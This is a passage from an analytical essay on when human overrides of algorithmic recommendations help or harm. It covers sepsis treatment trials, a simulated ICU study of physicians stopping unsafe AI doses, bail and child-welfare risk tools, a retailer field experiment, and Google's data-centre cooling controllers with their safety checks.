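A randomised trial removes much of this doubt, because chance decides who gets which treatment. In late 2026, Deutsches Ärzteblatt's *Septischer Schock* (2026) reported one from Salt Lake City in which earlier vasopressin improved neither survival nor other outcomes. Europa Press' *Administrar antes un medicamento para el choque séptico no mejora la supervivencia* (2026) attributes the work to Intermountain Health, a hospital group there. It appears to be the trial registered as the *Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic Trial*, with 2,050 participants. According to the registry entry that Syfrah (2024) reproduces, each hospital alternated monthly between recommending a higher and a lower noradrenaline threshold for starting vasopressin. If this is the same trial, doctors could still ignore the recommendation, so the trial measured the effect of the advice,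 which may be smaller than the effect of the timing.

The AI Clinician tended to recommend less fluid than doctors gave, and a second trial is relevant to that tendency. *Vasopressors or Fluids in Early Septic Shock* (ARISE FLUIDS Investigators, 2026) compared restricted fluid and early vasopressors with more fluid and later vasopressors. Patients in the restricted-fluid group did not have more days alive and out of hospital by day 90.

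Neither trial used a learned rule. Each compared strategies meant for all patients, whereas reinforcement learning is supposed to pick out the patients who would benefit. In the OVISS data, three simple thresholds for starting vasopressin did worse than the doctors' actual practice, so the failure of a simple strategy doesn't refute the learned one. But the OVISS rule is not very selective, since it gives vasopressin to 87% of patients. If earlier vasopressin doesn't help patients in general, a large benefit from the rule is harder to believe.

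There appears to be no published trial in which doctors received the OVISS rule's advice while treating patients. The Cleveland Clinic is piloting decision-support software that randomly assigns 300 patients to early or standard vasopressin, according to DecenTrialz's *Early Versus Late Adjunctive Vasopressin in Septic Shock*, but the software does not use reinforcement learning. Researchers keep building new systems from old records, such as the one for steroids that Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) describe in *Optimization of glucocorticoid administration in patients with sepsis using reinforcement learning*.

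### Can doctors catch a dangerous dose?

If nobody can be sure that a system's advice is good, it matters whether doctors can catch dangerous recommendations. Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, using a mock intensive care room with a mannequin as the patient, a working monitor, a paper chart and a researcher playing the nurse.

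Thirty-eight intensive care physicians each saw six patients, for a total of 228 trials. In each trial, the physician examined the patient, chose doses of fluid and the vasopressor noradrenaline for the next hour, saw the system's recommendation on a screen, and then chose again. Four of the six recommendations were safe and two were unsafe. One unsafe recommendation was a large increase in vasopressor for a patient with leaky heart valves whose blood pressure was already high.

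The researchers also asked whether the physician would stop the recommendation if it were about to be carried out automatically. They asked this separately because a physician can disagree with a dose without thinking it dangerous. The physicians would have stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones.

The study's summary gives a figure of 92% for unsafe recommendations. This includes physicians who asked for a senior colleague's opinion (or a second opinion, if they were senior themselves), on the reasonable assumption that the colleague would have stepped in. The 92% isn't comparable with the 29%, because physicians also asked for another opinion after 36% of the safe recommendations. Counted the same way, the figure for safe recommendations would be at least 36%.

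Junior physicians asked for help 70% of the time, compared with 28% for senior physicians. Junior physicians stopped slightly fewer unsafe recommendations themselves, but the difference could easily be due to chance. When requests for help are included, the two groups did about equally well.

Physicians who stopped a recommendation were sometimes still influenced by it. They changed their own prescriptions in 46% of trials after seeing the screen. Unsafe advice moved their vasopressor doses by an average of 0.08 µg/kg/min, compared with 0.01 for safe advice. The median noradrenaline dose at the onset of shock was only 0.05 among the Californian patients used to train the OVISS rule. The physicians whom unsafe advice moved most tended to be those who asked for another opinion, which is somewhat reassuring when a senior colleague is available.

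Nineteen of the physicians wore eye-tracking glasses that gave usable data. They fixated on the system's screen about 960 times in an unsafe scenario and 700 times in a safe one, or 37% more often. They did not look significantly more at the chart, the monitor, the patient or the explanations on the screen. These explanations included the gap in action value between the recommended dose and the alternatives, and the system's prediction of short-term mortality. Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024), in *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI*, report an average of 94 fixations on each explanation in unsafe scenarios and 75 in safe ones, but with so few physicians, this 25% rise could not be distinguished from chance. Physicians' ratings of an explanation's usefulness were unrelated to how much they had looked at it.

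In one of the two unsafe scenarios, the nurse made three scripted attempts to change the physician's mind about whether to stop the recommendation. Physicians kept their original decision in 95% of cases. Two physicians, both junior, accepted an unsafe dose that they had meant to stop. Two cases are too few to estimate how often this would happen on a ward, where the nurse would be a colleague with her own opinions.

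Some of the study's conditions favoured the doctors. The researchers invented the recommendations and made the unsafe ones extreme, which they acknowledge could inflate the share that doctors stopped. A third of the recommendations were unsafe, so doctors saw them often. There was no time pressure. The doctors also had good reason to be suspicious, because they were told that the tool had done well on past records but had not been tested prospectively. In other ways the task was harder than usual, because doctors normally set a blood pressure target and leave the nurse to adjust the dose, and they can watch how a real patient responds.

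### When stopping advice does more good than harm

Suppose a system makes 1,000 recommendations and 5% of them are unsafe. Nobody has measured the actual rate for a system in use. If doctors behave as they did in the simulation, they stop about 42 of the 50 unsafe recommendations (83%) and about 276 of the 950 safe ones (29%), or 6.6 safe recommendations for each unsafe one.

Whether this is a good trade depends on what each stop is worth. Let H be the average harm that a doctor prevents when she replaces an unsafe dose with her own. Let C be the average benefit that she throws away when she replaces a safe dose with her own. If *u* is the share of recommendations that are unsafe, then letting doctors stop them does more good than harm when

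0.83 × *u* × H > 0.29 × (1 − *u*) × C

which is the same as

H ÷ C > 0.29(1 − *u*) ÷ 0.83*u*

With *u* at 5%, the right-hand side is 6.6. So an unsafe dose has to do at least 6.6 times as much harm, compared with the doctor's own dose, as a safe one does good. The ratio changes quickly with the share of unsafe advice:

| Share of recommendations that are unsafe | Safe recommendations that doctors stop for each unsafe one |
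|---|---|
| 1% | 34.6 |
| 5% | 6.6 |
| 20% | 1.4 |
| 33% (as in the simulation) | 0.7 |

In an invented example, an unsafe dose raises the risk of death by 5 percentage points compared with the doctor's own dose. If safe advice lowers the risk by half a point, the doctors prevent 2.1 deaths per 1,000 recommendations by stopping unsafe doses and cause 1.4 by stopping safe ones, so they prevent 0.7 deaths overall. If safe advice lowers the risk by a full point, stopping safe doses causes 2.8 deaths, and the doctors' stops add about 0.7 deaths overall.

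Stopping safe advice does no harm if the doctor's own dose is just as good, so C is zero and any harm she prevents is pure gain. This may well be true for sepsis, because no trial has shown that a learned policy beats a doctor. But if C is zero, a hospital has no reason to buy the system. A hospital that installs one presumably believes that C is positive, and the more strongly it believes this, the more it should worry about the 276.

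Doctors reviewing the system's doses should also be compared with doctors working without the system. In the same example, the doctors let through about 674 safe recommendations and 8.5 unsafe ones, which is better than using their own doses as long as H is less than about 79 times C. Doctor and system together therefore do better than either alone when H is between 6.6 and 79 times C. Below that range, the system would do better unsupervised, and above it the hospital should switch the system off. The width of this range is the best argument in these figures for giving the doctor a veto.

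The calculation makes some generous assumptions. It treats each recommendation separately, although a patient who gets parts of two plans can do worse than under either one. It assumes that a doctor who stops a recommended dose gives exactly what she would have given without the recommendation, but the shifts in vasopressor doses suggest that she might not. It also leaves out the time doctors spend on reviews. Physicians in the eye-tracking study took an average of 5.4 minutes per patient, so 1,000 reviews at that pace would take 90 hours.

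Habli and colleagues see a dilemma in that last drawback. If the doctor forms her own opinion each time, the system adds little, and if she doesn't, she is accepting its advice blindly. The range above is a partial answer, since forming an independent opinion and then comparing it with the system's recommendation can beat both. But she has to keep forming her own opinion even after the system has been right several hundred times in a row.

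### Advice that is strange because it is better

Safe recommendations differ in value, but the calculation also counts them all equally. Advice that matches what the doctor already planned adds no benefit for the patient, however good it is, so a system can improve on current practice only by recommending something different. The doctor is likely to find those recommendations strange. If she stops them, each stop loses more benefit than stopping an average safe recommendation would.

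OVISS gives an idea of how often this would come up. The rule would start vasopressin in 87% of patients and doctors started it in 31%, so for at least 56 in every 100 patients the rule recommends a drug their doctors never gave. Festor, Nagendran and colleagues call the difficulty a "mysterious oracle dilemma", in which the system's advice is better on average but occasionally bad, and the doctor has to tell novel advice from harmful advice without being given any context.

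Their results suggest that doctors judge a recommended dose mainly by how far it is from their own. The physicians saw each recommendation just after choosing a dose themselves. They looked harder at extreme recommendations but didn't go back to the chart to find out why they were extreme. Comparing a recommendation with one's own dose works well for catching absurd doses, but it is a poor test of a dose that is merely new. The result also depends on which doctor makes the comparison. Nagendran and colleagues found that a physician's first choice of fluid differed from the group's average for the same patient by 217 ml an hour, on average, so a recommendation close to the group's average would have looked odd to quite a few of them. Since the doctors differed this much, either the exact dose matters little and the system has little to offer, or some of the doctors were far from the best dose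 and needed the advice.

The doctor also can't settle the matter by thinking harder. *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, a study of how doctors use AI information in sepsis, notes that evidence from many patients shows some treatment decisions are better than others, but that the person deciding can't necessarily know which at the time. She may not find out afterwards either, just as a doctor who never orders a biopsy may not learn what it would have shown.

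One way to avoid the problem is to approve only systems whose advice looks normal. In *Evaluating AI-based comprehensive clinical decision support for sepsis and ARDS* (2025), Angeli Gazola, Bishop and colleagues describe a test of this for a system that advises on patients with sepsis and failing lungs. They plan to show 350 clinicians nine written cases each, with a treatment plan from either the system or the real doctors, and ask them which produced it. If the clinicians can't tell, the researchers will take this as a strong early signal of safety. This is a sensible check before any patient is involved. But a system could pass by copying doctors' mistakes, and one that treated patients noticeably better than doctors do would fail.

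Festor, Jia and colleagues offer a better reply, which borrows from the way engineers test safety-critical machinery. They don't ask whether a doctor would have chosen the dose. They ask whether it belongs to a short list of known dangers, which clinical experts drew up in advance. Using records with 984,269 decision points, they counted how often doctors had done each of these things when the situation arose:

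| Hazard | Doctors' rate |
|---|---|
| Little or no fluid and no vasopressor, despite low blood pressure | 53.7% |
| The maximum vasopressor dose, despite high blood pressure | 2.5% |
| No fluid, despite low blood pressure and signs of low blood volume | 53.8% |
| The maximum fluid dose, despite normal blood pressure and signs of fluid overload | 37.4% |

The AI Clinician chose the hazardous action less often than the doctors in three of the four situations. There was no significant difference in the fourth, where a patient with low blood volume gets no fluid. The researchers then retrained the system with a penalty of 30 points for each hazardous decision. Across all four situations, the doctors had made 21,489 hazardous decisions, the original system recommended 20,079, and the retrained one recommended 18,929, or 12% fewer than the doctors. This test counts a dose as hazardous only if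 it matches a specific danger, so the system can still recommend unfamiliar doses.

The list can only be as good as the experts' knowledge, though, and the doctors' rates suggest that it is rough. Doctors' decisions were labelled unsafe in more than half of the cases of low blood pressure, and it is hard to believe that they were reckless that often. Some probably tolerated low pressure in patients who were otherwise fairly well, and a few of the patients may have been dying, with treatment withdrawn. Doctors also sometimes raise blood pressure on purpose after a brain haemorrhage. The researchers didn't measure whether the decisions they labelled unsafe led to worse outcomes. The penalty also discourages hazardous actions without ruling them out, and the retrained system still recommended one at 1.9% of decision points. A hard block would bring that to zero, but it would also stop the system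 from recommending treatment to raise blood pressure for a patient with a brain haemorrhage who needs it.

Automatic checks would also leave doctors with mostly subtler errors, because the checks are best at catching flagrant overdoses and underdoses, the errors that physicians caught so well in the simulation. Suppose that checks remove 40 of the 50 unsafe recommendations in the earlier example, and that doctors catch only half of the ten subtler ones that remain. If doctors still stop 29% of the safe advice, they will stop 55 safe recommendations for each unsafe one. To return to the earlier ratio of 6.6, they would have to stop no more than about 33 of the 950 safe recommendations, or 3.5%. Doctors could reasonably trust the system that much only if trials had shown that the unfamiliar doses work.

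## Bail, child welfare and retail: do human overrides improve decisions?

The researchers in the mock intensive care room knew which doses were unsafe because they had invented them, but in real work nobody labels the bad recommendations, so it is harder to find out whether people override the right ones. Reinforcement learning systems have left few field records that could show this. Courts, child-welfare offices and shops mostly use tools that predict one thing, such as whether a defendant will commit a new offence, and do not learn by reward. But people have overridden these tools thousands of times, with real consequences. Each decision is also largely separate from the others, unlike one dose in a long course of treatment.

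### Bail judges

After an arrest in the United States, a judge decides whether the defendant can go home until the trial. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) covers 37,855 of these decisions by 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city. A tool scored each defendant from 1 to 6 on the risk of missing court and on the risk of a new arrest. It recommended detention for anyone with the top score for new arrests, about 16% of cases, and release for everyone else. The judges overrode 54% of the recommendations to detain and 12% of those to release, or 18% overall.

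A judge may override the tool because she thinks the city locks up too many people. Misconduct will then rise because more defendants are free, even if she is very good at predicting who will misbehave. To remove this effect, Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the tool at the judge's own release rate. If she released 85 of 100 defendants, they estimated how much misconduct there would have been if the court had released the 85 with the lowest risk scores. Any difference in misconduct then comes from whom she chose to release.

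But she detained some of those 85, and nobody knows how they would have behaved if released. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem, in which the outcome is visible only for the choice that somebody made. Here, the share of judges who did worse than the tool could be anywhere from 0% to 98%, depending on whether we assume the best or the worst about the detained defendants.

Angelova and colleagues could work around this problem because the court assigned cases to judges almost at random within each shift, so all the judges saw similar defendants. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one judge releases 80% of the defendants below a certain score, and 14% of those released misbehave. A more lenient judge releases 90%, and 16% misbehave. If the trend continues, releasing all of them, as the tool would have done, would give a rate of 18%. The actual judges released most low-scoring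 defendants, so the researchers did not have to extend the trend very far.

The overrides raised misconduct by an average of 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. Among the roughly 31,000 defendants released, that is about 750 more people who missed court or were arrested again. Ninety per cent of the judges did worse than the tool, and nearly 70% would have done better by choosing at random whom to override.

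The other 10% of judges beat the tool. They had about the same experience, politics and demographics as their colleagues, although they were less likely to have worked in law enforcement. They overrode the tool about as often, and for defendants with similar scores. In a survey, they put more weight on mental health, drug use and money, whereas the weaker judges put more weight on demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also gave too much weight to an out-of-state address. After hearing a case in which another defendant on release had been arrested for serious violence, they detained more low-risk defendants, but misconduct did not detectably fall.

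Both groups had access to the same facts. Judges generally decided before the hearing, using a report that gave the charges, the defendant's housing and any warnings from court staff. The tool did not use much of this information. Having information that the tool lacked was therefore not enough to make a judge's overrides useful.

A court could not reliably identify the best 10% of judges in order to let only them override the tool and hold everyone else to its recommendations. The estimates for individual judges are too imprecise, and the best 10% overrode the tool about as often as the other judges did.

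### Child-welfare scores that were wrong

Call screeners in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, did better in one important respect. They decide which calls about possible child abuse or neglect to investigate. From August 2016, a tool gave them a risk score from 1 to 20, based on county records. If it predicted a high enough risk that a child would be removed from home, it marked the call as a "mandatory" investigation, which a screener could decline only with a supervisor's approval.

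For a while, a technical fault made database queries return zeros where there should have been entries, so the tool got some scores wrong. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, later worked out what the scores should have been. The fault had created a natural experiment that would have been unethical to run deliberately.

Screeners investigated 66% of the calls that the tool marked as mandatory, but only 57% of those it marked by mistake. They were better at spotting scores that were too low. Among calls with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose true score was higher and about 30% of the rest. After investigations, social workers offered services to over half of the families whose scores had been too low, compared with 15% of the other families in that range, which suggests that the screeners were not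 just lucky.

The 57% is less impressive because screeners still investigated most of the families the tool had wrongly marked. Some of those calls probably warranted investigation anyway, since the office investigated about 45% of all calls in the study. Below the highest scores, screeners showed no clear sign of noticing when a score was too high.

The most likely reason the screeners succeeded where most of the judges failed is that their tool's errors were easier to catch. The screeners had heard the call and could open the county's records, where they could see entries that the tool had missed. A judge whose tool had the right facts could beat it only by weighing those facts better or by making good use of other ones, which is much harder than noticing a missing record. De-Arteaga and colleagues also point out that the screeners had learned to do the job before the tool arrived.

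The two studies also used different tests. De-Arteaga and colleagues tested whether people follow wrong scores less often than right ones, as the intensive care doctors did with unsafe and safe doses. They did not test whether the screeners made better decisions than the tool would have made alone. The sepsis figures showed that people can follow bad recommendations less often than good ones and still decide no better than the tool would alone.

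### A shop that ignored some of its buyers

A car-parts retailer ran a randomised test of overrides that no court could run. Its tool forecast demand for each part in each store and flagged poor sellers for removal. The company's buyers rejected 71.24% of the recommendations (quoted in Grand-Clément and Pauphilet) and kept the parts on the shelves. Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020), in *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power*, then had the company honour the overrides in some stores and ignore them in others, chosen at random. The trial lasted 12 months and covered more than 30,000 products.

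This removes the selective labels problem, because the researchers could see what happened both when an override took effect and when the company followed the tool despite the override. On average, the overrides reduced profitability by 5.77%.

For new products, the buyers raised it by more than 23%, according to *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?* (2021), an account from Kushwaha's own institution, George Mason University. The buyers lost money on mature and declining products, which were the vast majority of the stock. An independent shop has almost no sales history for a new car's parts, because drivers take the car to the dealer while it is under warranty. But the dealers buy from manufacturers, and the shop's buyers know people there who may share the information over a drink.

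If the buyers had overridden the tool only on new products, the trial would have shown a gain. They overrode it far more widely, which fits the suggestion that people give an algorithm about the same weight whether or not they know something it doesn't. The retailer's problem is easier to fix than the court's because the retailer doesn't have to find out which buyers are good. It could accept overrides on new products and follow the tool on old ones. Kushwaha and Kesavan instead suggest letting the buyers choose which products to stock and having the algorithm distribute them among the stores.

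### Court trials with and without the recommendation

Researchers can't set aside a judge's decision, but they can randomise whether the judge sees the tool's advice. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial of this kind covering 1,891 first arrests in Dane County, Wisconsin. The tool, the Public Safety Assessment, recommended either cash bail or release on a signature.

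Random assignment lets researchers measure whether the advice helps, even though nobody sees what the people given cash bail would have done if released on a signature. In an invented example, two groups of 1,000 defendants each contain the same unknown number, S, who would stay out of trouble if released. Judges without the tool release 700 people, of whom 560 stay out of trouble, so they impose S − 560 unnecessary bails. Judges with the tool release 720, of whom 580 stay out of trouble, so they impose S − 580. The advice has prevented 20 unnecessary bails, whatever S is. In both groups, 140 of those released commit new offences, so the advice has not reduced safety.

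An early analysis, *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), found that the tool's advice had little overall effect on the judge's decisions. In a later analysis, Ben-Michael and colleagues found that the judge disagreed with the tool in just over 30% of cases. Seeing the recommendation raised agreement by 5.6 percentage points but did not significantly change the share of wrong decisions.

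Letting the tool decide alone would have been worse, because it would have imposed more unnecessary bail. The judge's own decisions were preferable if an unnecessary bail is at least 1.78 times as bad as a release that leads to a new offence. Below that ratio the data were inconclusive, and the tool was not preferable under any weighting that Ben-Michael and colleagues tried. Their data are interim, and they use them mainly to illustrate the method.

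This result may be consistent with the one from the mid-Atlantic city, because the two comparisons differ. Angelova and colleagues held the release rate fixed, so they measured only how well the judges and the tool ranked defendants. The Wisconsin comparison used the tool's actual recommendations, which were harsher than the judge's decisions. A tool can rank people well and still recommend bail for too many of them if its cut-off is in the wrong place. If that happened in Wisconsin, the county could fix much of the problem by moving the cut-off.

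In a larger trial of the same tool in Utah, judges who overrode it usually imposed bail, whereas those in Wisconsin usually spared people bail. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) describes 9,855 first arrests in four Utah counties, where judges decided from paper files without a hearing. Judges imposed cash bail on about 80% of the people whom the tool would have released when they did not see its recommendation, and on about 72% when they did. The tool's scores work the same way everywhere, but overrides went in different directions because each place has its own rule for turning scores into recommendations. A finding about overrides in one state may therefore not apply in the other.

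Raw outcomes in the Utah records can also mislead, because they don't establish whether imposing bail was the right decision. Among people the tool would have released, in cases where the judge didn't see its advice, 9.8% of those the judges released were arrested again within two years, compared with 14.0% of those given bail. The judges seem to have picked out the riskier people, but some of those given bail spent time in jail, where they had no chance to offend, so their risk on release may have been higher than 14.0%. It may also have been lower, if bail itself made some of them more likely to offend.

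### How people change with practice

In both trials, judges saw the advice in some cases and not in others. This design assumes that using the tool doesn't affect how a judge later decides cases without it. Wang and Baiocchi (2026) explain what goes wrong if it does in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*. They reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic advice and found that only 51 dealt with this effect.

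They separate several effects, which are easiest to see with invented figures for one judge:

| Situation | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| Has never used the tool | 70% |
| Uses it for the first time | 75% |
| Uses it after a year of regular use | 68% |
| Loses access after a year of regular use | 65% |

The advice immediately improves her performance by 5 points. Habituation then lowers it by 7 points, perhaps because she has stopped checking, so adopting the tool leaves her 2 points worse off. Her unaided skill has also fallen by 5 points. In a trial randomised case by case at the end of that year, she would score 68% with the tool and 65% without it, so the tool would appear to help.

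To avoid this, Wang and Baiocchi would give some people the tool throughout, give others no access to it, and have the rest start or stop using it at different times. The Wisconsin researchers looked for effects that carried over from one case to the next and found none, but they acknowledged their test might have been too weak to detect them.

The Allegheny results may have a similar weakness. They cover only the first 17 months of the tool's use, when screeners had recently worked without it. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether new screeners who have always had a score would catch the same errors. The judges in the mid-Atlantic city, by contrast, worked in a court that had used risk scores since the mid-2000s.

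### What 106 experiments found

Field studies are few, so laboratory work is a useful check on the pattern they show. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments from January 2020 to June 2023. In more than 95% of the arrangements studied, the person made the final decision after receiving the system's input.

They compared each pair with the person or the system, whichever did better alone, so a positive result means complementarity. Their measure, Hedges' *g*, is the difference between two averages divided by the spread of individual scores. By convention, 0.2 is a small difference and 0.5 a medium one.

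| Experiments | Pair compared with the better of the two alone (*g*) |
|---|---|
| All | −0.23 |
| Person stronger alone | +0.46 |
| System stronger alone | −0.54 |
| Choosing between set options | −0.27 |
| Creating something, such as a text or picture | +0.19 (could be chance) |

The pairs did beat people working alone, by 0.64, so advice helped the people who received it. But on average, using only the stronger party would have been better.

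One set of experiments tested different tasks using the same interface and equally accurate systems. People spotting fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time, the system 73% and the two together 69%. People identifying birds were right 81% of the time, the system 73% and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at recognising when the system is wrong about it. If so, people who are bad at a task would need the system's advice most but would also be poor at judging when to reject it.

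The field evidence partly supports the idea that overrides help when the person can judge the case better than the system. The bail tool ranked defendants better than the typical judge, and most judges' overrides did harm. The buyers had better information than the system about new parts, and their overrides of those recommendations helped.

However, the average of −0.23 is a poor forecast for any particular job, because almost all the variation between the results (97.7%) reflects real differences between the experiments, and the measured factors explain only part of it. The split by strength is more useful, but as systems improve, a task on which people are stronger today may be one on which the system is stronger in a year. A person's final call on that task, which used to help, will then tend to do harm.

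Dividing the work between the person and the system in advance might avoid the problem. Only three of the experiments did this, and their combined result was positive, at 0.22, but so uncertain that it is weak evidence.

### What separates useful overrides from harmful ones

The typical experiment in this collection gave people one session of about 30 decisions and never told them whether they were right. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers behind the meta-analysis and found that only 10 gave participants feedback on outcomes. The average effect was +0.12 with feedback and −0.17 without it.

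The difference was larger when the system also explained its advice. Pairs with explanations and feedback scored +0.30, and pairs with explanations alone scored −0.31. This is plausible because an explanation can sound convincing even when the advice is bad, and people need to see results to learn which explanations to believe. But the positive averages could be due to chance, and no study randomised whether people received feedback, so the studies that offered it may have differed in other ways.

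Feedback in real jobs is also one-sided. A judge may hear that a defendant she released went on to commit a crime, but she can't learn whether someone she detained would have behaved well. The feedback she gets may be a single shocking case, and the weaker judges in the mid-Atlantic city reacted to such cases by detaining the wrong people. She would learn more from a summary comparing how her released defendants did with how those of other judges did at the same release rate. The retailer's buyers could have had even better feedback, because the stores that ignored their overrides recorded what happened without them.

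A person's private information helps only if it is relevant, and people who are free to act on it may also override the system for other reasons. According to Grand-Clément and Pauphilet, the system that recommended box sizes in Alibaba's warehouses did not account for items that fold or compress, so packers could sometimes use a smaller box. Packers also switched to larger boxes, possibly because those take less effort to pack.

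Some overrides are right even though the prediction is correct, because the system was never given one of the goals. A risk score estimates what a defendant will do if released, but not whether bail would make any difference or how much jail would harm the defendant. Imai and colleagues distinguish people who would stay out of trouble either way, people whose offence bail would prevent, people who would offend either way, and people whom bail would make more likely to offend. Two defendants with the same risk score can belong to different groups, and a judge would have good reason to treat them differently if she could tell which was which. Child-welfare screeners also have to consider more than risk, such as the date of the family's last investigation and the number of investigators available.

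Decision makers also have goals of their own. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (2024), Angelova, Dobbie and Yang found that just before a vote, judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain. Their behavior soon returned to normal, and misconduct hardly changed in the meantime. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, found that a recommendation of leniency increased lenient bail decisions by 30–40% in borderline cases, apparently because it changed the consequences a judge might face for such a decision. A release that goes wrong is presumably easier to defend if the tool recommended it. When judges follow the tool to protect themselves, their agreement is not evidence that its advice is good, and they will override it least often where they are most exposed to blame.

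If a tool leaves out a legitimate goal, building that goal into the tool is usually better than relying on overrides. A county that thinks unnecessary bail is worse than a missed offence can write this into the rule that turns scores into recommendations. Otherwise each judge has to correct for it, and a defendant's chance of going home depends on which judge is on shift.

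## Cooling data centres and buildings: from recommendation to direct control

People can also write their requirements into a system in advance and let it act, instead of correcting its recommendations one at a time. Google moved to this approach for cooling its data centres. In 2016, operators vetted an AI system's recommendations and carried them out by hand. By 2018, the system was adjusting the equipment itself, within limits the operators had set.

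### Why the operators gave up the final call

Data centres use pumps, chillers and cooling towers to remove heat from their servers. *DeepMind AI Reduces Google Data Centre Cooling Bill by 40%* (Evans and Gao, 2016) describes how Google and its AI lab DeepMind trained neural networks on past sensor readings to run this equipment more efficiently. One group of networks predicted power usage effectiveness (PUE), which is the building's total energy use divided by the energy its computers use. Two more groups predicted temperature and pressure over the next hour, to check that a recommendation would not break an operating limit.

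When Google tested the system on a live data centre, the energy used for cooling fell by 40%, and all overhead energy (everything except the computers) fell by 15%. The saving as a share of total energy is much smaller than 40%. If a hypothetical site used 12 units of overhead for every 100 units of computing, a 15% cut would save 1.8 units, or 1.6% of its total energy, which is still a lot of money for a company of Google's size.

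According to ITPro's *Google cuts datacentre energy use thanks to AI*, Google first tried the system on 1% of its servers, then expanded it to a double-digit percentage, and planned to use it in all its data centres the following year. As the system expanded to more sites, people had more recommendations to carry out.

*Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) reports that operators had learned some useful practices from the recommendations, such as spreading the cooling load across more equipment. But carrying out the advice took too much effort and supervision, and the operators asked whether they could get similar savings without doing it by hand. Their request led to a system that controls the cooling directly and makes a decision every five minutes, or 288 a day. An operator who spent one minute approving each decision would need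 almost five hours a day. A busy operator would probably follow only some of the advice, which can be worse than following none.

### What replaced approval

Gamble and Gao list eight safety mechanisms. Between them, they cover most of what an operator might catch when approving an action:

| What could go wrong | What deals with it under direct control |
|---|---|
| The action breaks a known limit | The cloud system checks it against limits that operators wrote, and the on-site controller checks it again against its own |
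| The system has little evidence that the action is good | It estimates its confidence in every possible action and drops those with low confidence |
| The plant breaks a limit after the action | Continuous monitoring detects this, and the plant switches automatically to a neutral state, with a smooth transfer to avoid sudden changes |
| The cloud system becomes unavailable | The plant and the cloud stay in constant communication, and the older rules serve as a backup |
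| An operator is unhappy with what the system is doing | The operator can leave AI control at any time, and a human override beats any AI action |

In Baum and Laux's terms, the operator thus changed from a gate to a switch, which means the system still acts if nobody is at the desk.

The two limit checks protect against a faulty instruction from the cloud, but they can't catch a danger that nobody wrote down. Suppose the system is about to start the fan on a cooling tower where a contractor is working. An operator who had to approve the action might remember the contractor. Under direct control, she has to think of him beforehand and take the tower out of service.

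The confidence filter also has a drawback. It removes untried actions along with bad ones, because either can have low confidence. Google also restricted the system to a narrower operating range than was possible. Gamble and Gao acknowledge that this sacrificed some energy savings for safety, and they expected to widen the range as the technology matured.

### Did removing the person save energy?

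When direct control began, the plants were 12% more efficient than their historical baseline. Nine months later, the improvement was about 30%. Both figures are lower than the 40% from 2016, but the data don't show that direct control was worse than advice. They also don't show that the operators' absence caused the rise from 12% to 30%.

The 40% reported in 2016 is a fall in the energy used for cooling, while the 2018 figures are in kilowatts per ton, the power needed for each unit of cooling delivered. If the servers gave off a fifth less heat, cooling energy would fall by roughly a fifth even if the kilowatts per ton stayed the same. The baselines also differ. The 2016 test switched the recommendations on and off at one data centre, while the 2018 figures compare several data centres with their own past performance. The 2018 system also operated within a narrower range.

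Gamble and Gao credit more data for the rise to 30%, and the number of training examples did grow from roughly 12 million to over 80 million. But their graph covers less than a full year, from September 2017 to July 2018, so the weather may have contributed. One operator was impressed by how the system used winter conditions to produce colder water than normal.

To measure the effect of removing the person, Google would have had to run the same system on the same plant, with operators approving its actions on some days and not on others. No such test appears to have been published. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) also reports that other researchers criticised the 40% figure for its lack of peer review and reproducibility.

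### A building controller, step by step

A later system is much better documented. Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022), in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, describe how DeepMind, Google and the building-equipment company Trane ran the cooling plants of two sites. One was a university campus. The other contained shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. The reward was the negative of the energy used, so the system earned more by using less. Every five minutes, it went through these steps:

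1. It read 50 measurements, such as temperatures, water flows and which machines were running. Engineers had selected these from 176.
2. It generated about 100,000 candidate actions. Each was a complete set of 12 settings, such as the temperature of the chilled water and the number of pumps in use, and each obeyed 59 limits on the settings themselves.
3. Ten neural networks predicted what each candidate would do to energy use over the next 15 minutes, and to 24 readings that had to stay within limits.
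4. It discarded the candidates that were predicted to break a limit, with a safety margin that grew with the disagreement between the networks.
5. It usually chose the remaining candidate with the lowest predicted energy use, after a penalty for disagreement. In 5% of decisions, about 14 a day, it tried something promising but uncertain.
6. The building's own management system checked the action and could change it before passing it to the equipment.

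Engineers retrained the networks every day on all the data collected so far.

The margin in step 4 is one standard deviation of the networks' predictions. Here is how it works with invented numbers, for a plant whose water must not get warmer than 45°F (about 7°C):

| Candidate | Predicted water temperature (°F) | With margin | Predicted power (kW) | With penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 44.2 ± 0.5 | 44.7 | 500 ± 10 | 510 |
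| B | 44.6 ± 0.7 | 45.3 | 470 ± 10 | Discarded |
| C | 44.0 ± 0.4 | 44.4 | 490 ± 30 | 520 |

B uses the least power, and its average prediction is within the limit, but the networks' predictions for it differ too much to pass the safety filter. Of the other two, the system normally picks A. When it explores, disagreement between the networks counts in a candidate's favour, so C scores 460 and A scores 490, which makes C the likelier choice. The next day's networks then learn from C's actual results. The safety filter still applies during exploration, so B remains excluded.

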